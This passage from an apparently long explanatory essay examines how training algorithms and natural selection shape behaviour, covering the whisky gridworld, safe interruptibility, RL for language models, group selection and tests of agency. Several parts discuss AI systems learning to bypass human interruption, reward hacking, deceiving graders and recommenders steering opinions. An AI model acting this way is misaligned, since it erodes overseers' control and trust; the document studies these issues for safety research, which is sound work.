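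The second half of that explanation is right, but the distinction between on-policy and off-policy doesn't predict which algorithms learn to drink the whisky. Langlois and Everitt repeated the experiment on a smaller grid, where drinking replaced 90% of later actions with random ones that mostly led away from the gold. Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky even though it is on-policy, because it draws the next action from its current policy before the whisky has interfered. Empirical Sarsa avoided the whisky, and so did an *evolution strategy*, a method that tries many slightly different policies and moves towards those with the highest total reward. To avoid the whisky, the update rule therefore has to use the next action as it is *after* the modification.

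They note that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would also avoid the whisky if the program logged the chosen action, as with the motor. This remedy works only if the modification depends only on the state and the action the policy chose there. If it also depends on the rest of the policy, as when an inspector examines the whole network, it cannot be rewritten as part of the environment's response.

### Whether a reward maximiser protects itself

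To predict whether a system trained to maximise reward will protect its own ability to act, we need to know its update rule and what it logs, as well as the reward. People often argue that any such system will protect itself, because a damaged system earns less. This argument describes what a well-informed agent would do if it wanted reward, so it applies to the evolution strategy, which avoided the whisky, but fails for a Q-learner that logs executed actions, which walks into the damage however much reward it loses.

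Q-learners can still learn to protect themselves in some cases. If a damaged wheel makes every "forward" slower, the program still logs "forward", and the lower rewards count against whatever damaged the wheel. The same happens with the faulty motor if the robot has no sensor to detect what the motor did, since the program can then log only the command it sent. Q-learning ignores damage only where the log records that the system did something other than what its policy chose.

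The same mathematics applies when people stop or override a system, but in that case a designer may prefer the algorithm that ignores modifications. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, proved that Q-learning does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions and that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property. In Langlois and Everitt's tests, the algorithms that drank the whisky did not interfere with human control, while those that avoided the whisky learned to bypass it. A designer who wants a system to avoid damage but accept interruption has to treat the two differently in the log.

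Search on total reward is fairly rare, partly because it has practical disadvantages. It uses only each policy's total reward and ignores which step led to which reward. In one test, the evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more experience than the other algorithms. Q-learning is efficient partly because it assumes that the system will carry out its choices, but the same assumption prevents it from accounting for faults.

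### What changes with policy gradients

The theorems don't cover the policy-gradient methods that companies use to train language models, but Langlois and Everitt ran REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, on one extra problem. It has three options, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and an option becomes more likely to happen the less probability the policy gives it. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa put all their probability on the best option and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy put about two-thirds on the worst option and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability between the options with rewards of 1 and 0, and its average was the lowest, at −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave explaining its behaviour to future work.

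In the motor example, REINFORCE multiplies each update at the fork by the reward that actually followed, without assuming anything about the next action. A brings an average reward of 4.5 and B brings 5.4, so the policy moves towards B however the program logs the ramp. The updates therefore account for faults in later steps automatically.

A fault in the current step is more awkward. Take the robot that can go forward for 10, with a failure rate of one half, or reverse for a sure 6. If the program logs the chosen action, "forward" averages 5 and REINFORCE learns to reverse. If it logs the executed action, the result depends on the baseline $b$ that engineers subtract from the reward. With one score per action, the average pushes on the scores for "forward" and "reverse" are proportional to

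$$\pi_f\left(5 + \tfrac{b}{2} - \bar r\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_r\,(6 - \bar r),$$

where $\pi_f$ and $\pi_r$ are the policy's probabilities and $\bar r$ is the average reward. With no baseline, the update treats "forward" as worth 5, which is correct. With a baseline of 5, it treats "forward" as worth 7.5, and the policy learns to go forward. This happens because a failed attempt pays 0, which is below the baseline, and the update blames "stall" for it. A baseline leaves the expected update unchanged only when the logged action comes from the policy's own probabilities.

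Engineers can correct for the mismatch with an *importance ratio*, the probability the policy assigned to an action divided by the probability that the system carried it out. For "forward" this ratio is 2, so a reward that arrives half as often as it should counts double, and the update treats "forward" as worth 10. The corrected update is right for a robot whose motor works at this step. At the fork, the update still uses the rewards that actually followed, so the policy still picks B. With this correction, the algorithm makes the same choices as empirical Sarsa in both versions of the problem.

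Language models have a mismatch of this kind in ordinary training. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that one program writes the model's answers and another computes the updates. Both load the same network, but small numerical differences lead them to assign different probabilities to the same word. The usual remedy is the importance ratio, which here corrects for the difference in each word's probability but not in the probability of the text before it. On the rare words where the two probabilities differ sharply, the ratio can be large enough to make training unstable. Engineers therefore often cap it and accept some bias, so the update falls somewhere between the corrected and the uncorrected one.

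Some modifications are deliberate, such as when the software that writes answers excludes very unlikely words. This is common, and it means the policy that acts is a trimmed version of the one in training. For the large model *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the developers recorded which words the software had excluded at each point and excluded the same ones when computing the update, so both policies were trimmed in the same way. The experiments in *Stale but Stable* (2026) avoided the problem by switching the trimming off.

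Numerical mismatches like these are very different from self-damage. A language model that uses software tools could, for example, damage itself by deleting a program it needs, which would make its later commands fail. The log contains each command as the model wrote it, so the failure is part of the environment's response. Policy-gradient training should then count the damage, as REINFORCE does at the fork, as long as it lowers the reward within the same episode.

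There is little direct evidence on this. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the whisky problem and eight others into text. They gave four language models the grid and the available moves, but not the rules. All four scored close to the estimated maximum on the whisky problem with no training on it, so those scores reflect what the models could already do. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but on four of the other problems. Training one of those smaller models on the whisky grid twice, once with each kind of log, could test whether the distinction matters for language models and would take fairly little compute.

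## Checking what the search can reach

An optimisation process has to reach a better option step by step, with each step depending on what the previous ones produced, whereas a person who thinks of a better option can switch to it directly. A forecaster can therefore identify the objective correctly, work out which consequences the update rule counts, and still predict an outcome that the process never reaches. Biologists made the best-known mistake of this kind.

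### Restrained breeding and cannibal beetles

In the early 1960s, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding for the good of their group. *Levels of Selection* (Sinervo, 1997) explains the reasoning that groups that breed too fast use up their food and die out, so the surviving groups are the ones whose members hold back. George Williams and other critics replied that an individual that doesn't hold back leaves more offspring than its neighbours, so its descendants soon take over the group. Individuals also reproduce much faster than groups die out. A famine has no effect on selection until it happens, though somebody in charge of the group would see it coming.

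The critics thought that selection between groups could outweigh selection within them only under rare conditions, such as when groups were very small and differed greatly in survival. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, artificially imposed strong group selection on flour beetles. Every 37 days he selected whole populations by their number of adults, favouring the largest in one treatment and the smallest in another. In a control series, selection acted only on individuals within each population.

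The beetle populations under different selection treatments diverged within three or four generations. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. The controls fell from over 200 adults to about 50, although nobody was selecting them for small size. Choosing the largest populations seems mostly to have prevented that decline.

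Cannibalism partly explains why the small populations were small. It became more common where Wade selected for small populations and less common where he selected for large ones. Eating a neighbour's young makes the group smaller and also gives the cannibal an advantage within it. In the small-population treatment, selection between groups and selection within them therefore both favoured cannibalism, whereas only selection between groups favoured laying fewer eggs, the restraint one might have expected.

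Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, uses the experiment in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He describes the human brain as a search process that mostly generates options the person would rank highly. In a tribe short of food, somebody might propose one child per couple, but nobody would propose having as many children as possible and eating the neighbours' children. A biologist who imagines being in charge of evolution therefore doesn't think of the second option either. Natural selection doesn't exclude options that people would find unacceptable. Yudkowsky thinks the two behaviours are about equally simple as mutations, and that the cannibals would quickly replace the restrained breeders.

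He adds that pointing out the mistake rarely corrects it. People who would never claim that evolution thinks as they do still find reasons why it should reach their preferred solution. A forecaster who removes the words "wants" and "tries" from an argument should therefore check whether the conclusion still has any support.

Yudkowsky oversimplifies the biology. He writes that adult beetles ate eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", but Wade's abstract mentions no preference for females, and *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* (Baer, Travis and Higgins, 2000) attributes the changes in population size to larvae eating eggs. The experiment also cannot show that selection never produces restraint. Goldsby and colleagues bred groups of self-copying computer programs in which each program gained most by doing the task with the highest reward, while groups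 spread by covering many different tasks. Under both pressures, groups covered an average of 4.5 of the five tasks, compared with 0.8 when programs competed only within groups. In groups of mixed ancestry, the programs doing the tasks with the highest rewards also evolved to limit their own reproduction, which let the others survive.

Selection for a group trait sometimes produces no detectable change. Over six rounds, Baer and colleagues selected some tanks of small fish for large populations and others for small ones. At the end, the tanks selected for large populations averaged about 160 fish and the others about 143, a difference the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. They suspected that their populations were too large or that too many fish moved between them, since they pooled the fish from the chosen tanks before each new round.

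Pooling could matter because it breaks up the combinations of individuals that produced the trait. In *Multilevel selection*, Goodnight (2005) describes an experiment on communities of two beetle species in which the response to selection disappeared when he raised each species alone. The response in population size didn't return when he raised each species with an unselected partner. The review lists a dozen laboratory studies of group selection and reports that all of them found a response, but it doesn't include the work on fish.

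### Selection that lowers the average score

Selection for high scores can fail to raise the average score, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player then leaves offspring of its own type in proportion to its payoff.

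If a share $x$ of the population cooperates, a cooperator gets $3x$ on average and a defector gets $1 + 4x$, so defectors always do better. Starting from 1% defectors, more than half the population defects after nine generations and 97% after twelve. The average payoff, $1 + 3x - x^2$, falls from 2.99 to 1.09 over those twelve generations, and eventually to 1. A person choosing for the whole population would have kept everyone cooperating.

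The replicator equation shows what went wrong. Let type $i$ have share $x_i$ and payoff $f_i$, and let $\bar f$ be the average payoff. Then

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \underbrace{\sum_i x_i (f_i - \bar f)^2}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\sum_i x_i \frac{df_i}{dt}}_{\text{changing payoffs}}.$$

The first term is the variance of the payoffs, which is never negative. If every type has a fixed payoff, the second term is zero, so the average cannot fall and it is safe to say that "evolution maximises fitness". In the prisoner's dilemma, each new defector lowers everyone's payoff. When half the population cooperates, the first term is 0.56 and the second is −1.31, so the average falls. Saying that evolution maximises fitness here leaves out the second term, much as retraining the petrol forecast fitted the data but left out its own effect on them.

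William Muir of Purdue University met the same problem when breeding hens, as the biologist David Sloan Wilson recounts in *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, on the ProSocial World site. Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, and egg production fell, because those hens had outproduced their cage-mates by attacking them. When he bred instead from all the hens in the most productive cages, production rose by 160% in six generations. Wilson is a committed advocate of group selection, but readers can reject his wider views and still accept that breeding from the most productive individuals was a poor way to increase egg production.

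A single gene can also spread while making its carriers less fertile. Male mice with one copy of the *t-allele* pass it to 85–95% of their sperm instead of half, and males with two copies are sterile. Sinervo reports a calculation by the geneticist Richard Lewontin that the gene should reach a frequency of 70%, but the observed frequency was 36%. Sinervo's explanation is that mice live in groups with about two males, so a group can easily end up with only sterile males and die out, which removes its copies of the gene from the population.

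### When biologists may speak of agents

Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes treating organisms as agents from treating natural selection itself as an agent, sometimes called Mother Nature, that chooses the fittest of the available options.

Okasha defends the first habit when the organism has what he calls *unity of purpose*, meaning its traits evolved to serve one overall goal. A mouse with the t-allele falls short of this, because one of its genes spreads at the expense of its fertility. He is more doubtful about the second habit, since selection often doesn't produce what a rational chooser would pick, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

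In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Peter Godfrey-Smith accepts that talk of agents can help people find hypotheses, but he thinks stories about hidden agents with agendas appeal to us so strongly that we keep telling them after they stop helping. He would rather describe a population by features that a biologist could in principle measure, such as how reliably offspring resemble their parents and how smoothly fitness changes when an organism changes slightly. Where small changes make large, erratic differences to fitness, selection tends to get stuck, however good the distant alternatives are.

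Both accounts suggest checks for a trained network. The parts of such a network don't automatically share a purpose either, as the mismatch between the CoinRun program's critic and actor showed.

### Actions that nobody tries

Reinforcement learning has a further limit, because a policy trained by REINFORCE learns only from its own actions. Suppose it takes some action once in a million episodes. The chance that it tries the action at all in 100,000 episodes is

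$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095.$$

The action's reward doesn't appear in this formula, so even an action with a thousand times the reward of any other has about a 90% chance of never being tried. Training would need about 700,000 episodes for the action to have a 50% chance of being tried at least once.

The size of the reward matters a lot once the policy has tried the action. Under the first update rule for the two buttons, a single reward of 1 multiplies the odds of the rewarded press by 2.7, and a reward of 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. An engineer might therefore see no trace of a behaviour for most of a run before it quickly becomes common.

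Partial rewards make unlikely behaviour much easier to find. Suppose a trick consists of six choices, each of which the policy gets right one time in ten. If only the complete trick earns a reward, the policy will find it about once in a million attempts. If every correct choice earns a reward, the policy is rewarded for the first choice about once in ten attempts, and it can learn the six choices one after another. The boat that circled the lagoon received partial rewards of this kind, since each target gave points separately. When we look for loopholes in a scoring rule, it therefore helps to check whether a clumsy or incomplete version of the exploit would score anything.

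The figure of one in a million holds only at one point in training. A network uses the same parameters for many actions, so training on one task can change the probability of an untried action in another. Training a network to predict text can change that probability a lot, because the text may describe the action.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Before reinforcement learning, a company trains a *base model* to predict text. The base model can already solve some problems, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives it new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.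 If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

A base model might solve problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training might change these rates to 90% and zero. The average success rate for one attempt would rise from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, though, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only A.

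Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The trained models did better when each model had one or a few attempts at a problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On a benchmark called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. As training went on, accuracy on a single attempt rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

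Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. The researchers therefore checked the working by hand for the hardest problems that the models had solved. In an easier set, GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For the AIME, they checked only a handful of problems, and found valid solutions for five of six from the base model and four of six from the trained one. Programming tests are much harder to pass by guessing, and the researchers report that the base models solve a wider range of problems there too.

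They conclude that the training methods they studied make a model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already produce. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, known as *distillation*, did extend the range of solutions it could produce. This fits the limits of exploration, since distillation supplies solutions the model wouldn't have come up with itself.

Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) came to a different conclusion after training a small model for much longer, over 2,000 steps on varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base, using a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. This plausibly helps because a problem that the model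 almost never solves provides almost no rewards to learn from, but practice on easier ones may raise its success rate enough for learning to start.

These results don't directly contradict Yue and colleagues, who limited their claim to current methods and suggested longer training and repeated interaction with an environment as ways past the limit. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that randomly chosen words would eventually produce a correct solution, so "the base model can already do it" is meaningful only for a realistic number of attempts. I would not describe a student who gets a proof right once in a thousand tries as able to prove the theorem, but a training process can make use of a success rate that low.

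The method is probably the most useful part of this work for a forecaster. If a base model shows some unwanted behaviour a few times in a thousand samples, reinforcement learning can reach it and will tend to strengthen it if it is rewarded. Finding none in a thousand samples doesn't rule this out, because the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and a run that samples a million answers could then produce the behaviour about 3,000 times.

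### Broad basins

Even when a search finds an excellent solution, it may not stay there. Suppose the taxi program's loss has a second dip, so that the loss at $w$ is whichever of these is smaller:

$$(w-3)^2 + 0.1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 50\,(w-10)^2.$$

The best setting is $w = 10$, where the loss is zero. If gradient descent starts at 10.01 with a step size of 0.1, the dip is so steep that each step overshoots by more than the last. The program moves to 9.91, then 10.81, then 2.71, and from there it settles at 3, where the loss is 0.1, whereas someone who wanted a low loss would have stayed near 10.

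Gradient descent settles in a dip only if the step size times the curvature is less than 2. The curvature is 100 in the narrow dip and 2 in the broad one. This limit is why the original taxi program went out of control with a step size of 1.1. With a step size of 0.01, the program would have gone straight to 10 and stayed. The narrow dip is also harder to find. If the starting points were spread evenly between 0 and 20, only about a tenth would lie inside it.

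Training may also struggle to find policies that work only when carried out perfectly. A plan with twenty steps that must all succeed works 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, but only 12% of the time if each is 90% reliable. Small variations on a more forgiving plan with the same top score do better, so training is more likely to reach that plan and stay near it. Deceiving a careful grader may require near-perfect execution, because a half-competent lie can score worse than an honest mistake. Some have therefore suggested that developers penalise clumsy deception early, before a model gets good at deceiving. The idea is speculative, and it depends on early honesty lasting as the model becomes more capable.

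The breadth of a basin is hard to measure in a real network. In a common type of network, multiplying the weights in one layer by ten and dividing those in the next by ten leaves every output the same but changes the curvature a great deal. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, since each update changes the experience that later updates learn from, and so the basins move. Training the same policy several times from different random starts gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the runs end in different behaviour, the objective alone wasn't enough to predict how any of them would turn out.

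## Testing an agent description against a simpler one

Anyone who watches a trained system can find a goal that fits what it did. We could say that a robot driving in circles wants to drive in circles, or even that it wants to hit a wall when a fault sends it into one every morning. These goals fit the behaviour perfectly but add no information to a list of the robot's movements. To show that an agent description is worth using, we have to compare it with a simpler description.

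### A goal for every behaviour

We can construct a perfectly fitting goal for any system that responds to each situation in a fixed way. Let $\pi(h)$ be the action the system takes after a history $h$, and define a reward that pays 1 for that action and nothing for any other:

$$r(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If we define a reward by copying the system's behaviour, the system gets the highest possible reward at every step. But to work out the reward in a new situation, we'd already have to know what the system does there.

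*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) reports a theorem that any behaviour involving no chance is the only best behaviour for some goal in some imagined environment. For example, the environment can be one where any departure from the behaviour makes success impossible. Random behaviour can't be the only best one, because it is a mixture of fixed behaviours that would each do equally well. It still ties for best when the system can't affect whether the goal is achieved.

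A fair test needs a limited list of goals, drawn up before looking at the behaviour, and at least one rival description that doesn't mention goals.

### Six moves across a grid

Suppose a robot on a large grid can move north, south, east or west. Sixteen cells contain lamps of different colours, and only the red one lies to the east. The robot moves east six times without reaching it.

In the first description, the robot moves at random. In the second, it seeks one of the 16 lamps, each equally likely beforehand, and makes the right move with probability 0.9. In the third, it has a fixed direction, with each of the four equally likely beforehand, and moves that way with probability 0.9. We can ignore the other lamps and directions because they make six eastward moves very unlikely.

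| Description | Probability of six moves east |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | $(1/4)^6 \approx 0.00024$ |
| Seeks one of 16 lamps | $1/16 \times 0.9^6 \approx 0.033$ |
| Always goes one way | $1/4 \times 0.9^6 \approx 0.133$ |

"Always goes one way" beats the lamp-seeker by 4 to 1, even though the lamp-seeker beats random motion by about 136 to 1, which would convince most people who compared only those two. Both descriptions predict the moves equally well once we have picked the right lamp or direction, so the difference comes entirely from having to pick one lamp out of 16 rather than one direction out of four. If the grid had only two lamps, the same moves would favour the lamp-seeker by 2 to 1.

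Moving the red lamp would help tell the two descriptions apart. More moves east with the lamp where it is wouldn't, since both descriptions give each of them a probability of 0.9. If the lamp is moved due north of the robot, the lamp-seeker goes north with probability 0.9 and the one-way robot with probability 1/30. A single move north then shifts the odds by a factor of 27, from 4 to 1 against the lamp-seeker to almost 7 to 1 in its favour. A move east would instead bring them to 108 to 1 against it.

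Even then, the rule "step towards the red lamp" predicts the same moves as a desire to reach it. We could test which description fits better by building a wall between the robot and the lamp. A robot following the rule would walk into the wall, while one that wanted to reach the lamp and could plan would go round it.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this sort of comparison into a general method. They describe a *device* by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an *agent* by what it optimises. They give each type of description a starting probability of one half, then update these probabilities with Bayes' rule as the system acts.

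Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and more than $10^{14}$ fixed rules. The method also allows for noise in how a device follows its rule. In the agent descriptions, the triangle heads for one of the four balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of mistakes, and the method averages over the balloons and all possible rates. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

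| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of an agent than the perfect route to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues attribute the result for the clumsy route to how hard the blue balloon was to reach.

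Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would have predicted the 100 steps of random motion about 20 times better than the device description did. The device description came out ahead only because the agent description did even worse, so it is a good idea to include plain guessing in any such comparison.

Another trajectory shows that the result depends on which agents are considered. The triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. When the researchers considered only agents that never change their goal, the device description won by about a trillion to 1. When they included agents that occasionally switch goals, the agent description won by about 700 trillion to 1. So the device description may win only because the right kind of agent was left out.

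The list of devices also matters, because a device could contain a program that plans routes. If the comparison ignores computing time, the device description only needs to be longer than the agent description by the length of that program, however complicated the behaviour gets. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. The result then depends partly on how much computation the observer can do, which fits Dennett's view that the choice of stance is mostly a matter of effort.

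### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) raises two problems with judging agency by how well a goal compresses behaviour. If a system makes a single choice between two options, there is hardly anything to compress. And a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would look like an agent trying to stop the water. The paper instead proposes calling a system an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

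"Discovering Agents" illustrates the test with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it meant to 75% of the time and slides the opposite way otherwise. Its probability of getting the cheese is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$ if it sets off to the right, and 0.3 if it sets off to the left. An experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, which makes left the better choice, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. A mouse that adapts is choosing its direction because of where it leads, whereas a clockwork mouse would keep setting off to the right.

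The experimenter can also test what the mouse is after by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The same test gives different results for a training process and the model it produces. Suppose the two-button policy has been trained until it presses A more than 99% of the time, and we then move the reward from A to B. If the update rule is still running, the policy will eventually switch to B, so the training process counts as an agent. A policy frozen before the change will keep pressing A, so it doesn't count. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most reinforcement learning and for thermostats. A thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would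 do that. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only if we include the process that created it.

Even a training process can fail the test if the tester stops too early. Someone who watched only 20 presses after the swap would probably see no adaptation, because the policy wouldn't have tried B yet.

A frozen policy can also pass the test, as Branwen's network with a memory does when the rewards swap. A frozen language model might likewise adapt when a command stops doing what it used to, if the conversation reveals the change. Before applying the test, the tester has to decide what the system can observe and how long it has to respond.

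Some systems adapt to one change but not to another that reduces their performance just as much. In the example of the robot with a faulty motor, the Q-learner that logged executed actions took the ramp for a reward of 10, even though its motor failed half the time. If we repair the motor and halve the reward to 5, the average reward for trying the ramp is the same, but the learner learns to take the other route. Calling this learner an agent without saying which changes it adapts to would lead us to predict, wrongly, that it adapts to the motor's failures.

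Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly, but only under strong assumptions. Two of these are that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes, and that an agent always chooses the same option when several are equally good. REINFORCE breaks the second assumption, since it drifts between buttons that give the same reward. An experimenter should therefore repeat the training without changing anything, to see how much the behaviour varies on its own.

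The criterion has exposed a gap in one safety argument. An earlier proposal was to train a recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on real clicks, so that the recommender would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. The diagram used to defend the proposal didn't show where the user model came from. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers usually fit such a model to records of how people reacted to past recommendations. If people's opinions started to respond differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the recommender would be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

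### Several interpretations of one system

As part of a research programme on as-if agents, McGregor and colleagues suppose that an observer knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer may attribute a goal and a set of beliefs to the system if its behaviour gives it the best possible chance of reaching that goal at least once in the world those beliefs describe. That world doesn't have to resemble the real one.

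Even an observer who knows the behaviour completely can usually interpret it in many ways. A robot that always goes east may want a lamp that it believes is in the east, or it may be fleeing something that it believes is in the west. Classical decision theory also allows more than one set of utilities for the same preferences, but those sets are usually related by simple changes such as rescaling, whereas the interpretations of the robot's behaviour can have little in common.

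One of their examples shows how easily we can misread a system's beliefs. On its first step, a system has a 90% chance of succeeding and entering room X. Otherwise it fails and enters room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. On the second step, action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. If the system needs only one success, it should choose B, because it has nothing left to gain in X. Somebody who saw only the second step might conclude that the system was sure it was in Y, but it could equally believe that it was probably in X.

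The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether the approach of Orseau and colleagues can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. That doubt seems right if any goal is allowed, but Orseau and colleagues allowed only four, and their calculation is sound within that list. The verdict should therefore be reported with the list of goals. McGregor and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot yet say which permitted interpretation is more natural or useful.

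### How much better than chance

A numerical score avoids having to sort systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. They don't assume that it pursues the goal well. For a single decision among $n$ options, their model of an agent with utility function $U$ chooses option $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

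$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]}.$$

If $\beta$ is zero, the model chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best option more reliably. The score uses whichever $\beta$ fits the real policy $\pi$ best:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Suppose a mouse can turn left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing averages $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. The mouse's MEG score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

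A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative and the mouse's behaviour is just as predictable. Multiplying all the utilities by a constant doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't influence.

To avoid trivial goals, MacDermott and colleagues define goals over outcomes, not the system's own actions. Any fixed policy gets the maximum score if its goal-directedness is measured with respect to its own actions. For that reason, they say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

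The researchers tested the measure on a grid where a program has to reach one corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As the program acted at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell even though the program still acted optimally, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence that the program is aiming for it.

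When the researchers let a neural network search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high. The program always headed for the nearest target squares, so it looked strongly directed towards those squares alone. The best-fitting goal was therefore narrower than the one the researchers had set. The measure also describes behaviour only in the situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because they then spend their time in different places.

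### Models that stop measuring

A low score on a task can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by testing each skill on its own first. Their score compares a model's result with what it would have achieved by making full use of its skills:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its skills} - \text{random result}}.$$

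In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It gets up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and can measure them as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the height. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate how tall a tower it would build if it estimated every block that well. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's own 16.5 cm. Its score is $1.5/2 = 0.75$.

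The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models weren't fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. It had measured two blocks at 10.17 and 10.29 cm, a difference far smaller than the likely error.

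Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. They scored very high on planning and building two equal towers, even though no model did the task perfectly. GPT-4o scored lower because it was excellent at building towers to a given plan but did no better than the others when it also had to choose the plan. In an extra test, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what it was capable of.

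The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something more general than skill at one puzzle. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the models are too old for the results to reveal much about current ones. The score also covers only the goal given in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be pursuing another goal effectively.

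### Whether the goals are real

One can accept all these tests and still object that predicting a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal doesn't show that it has one. Dennett answered this objection in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", arguing that a pattern in data is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item.

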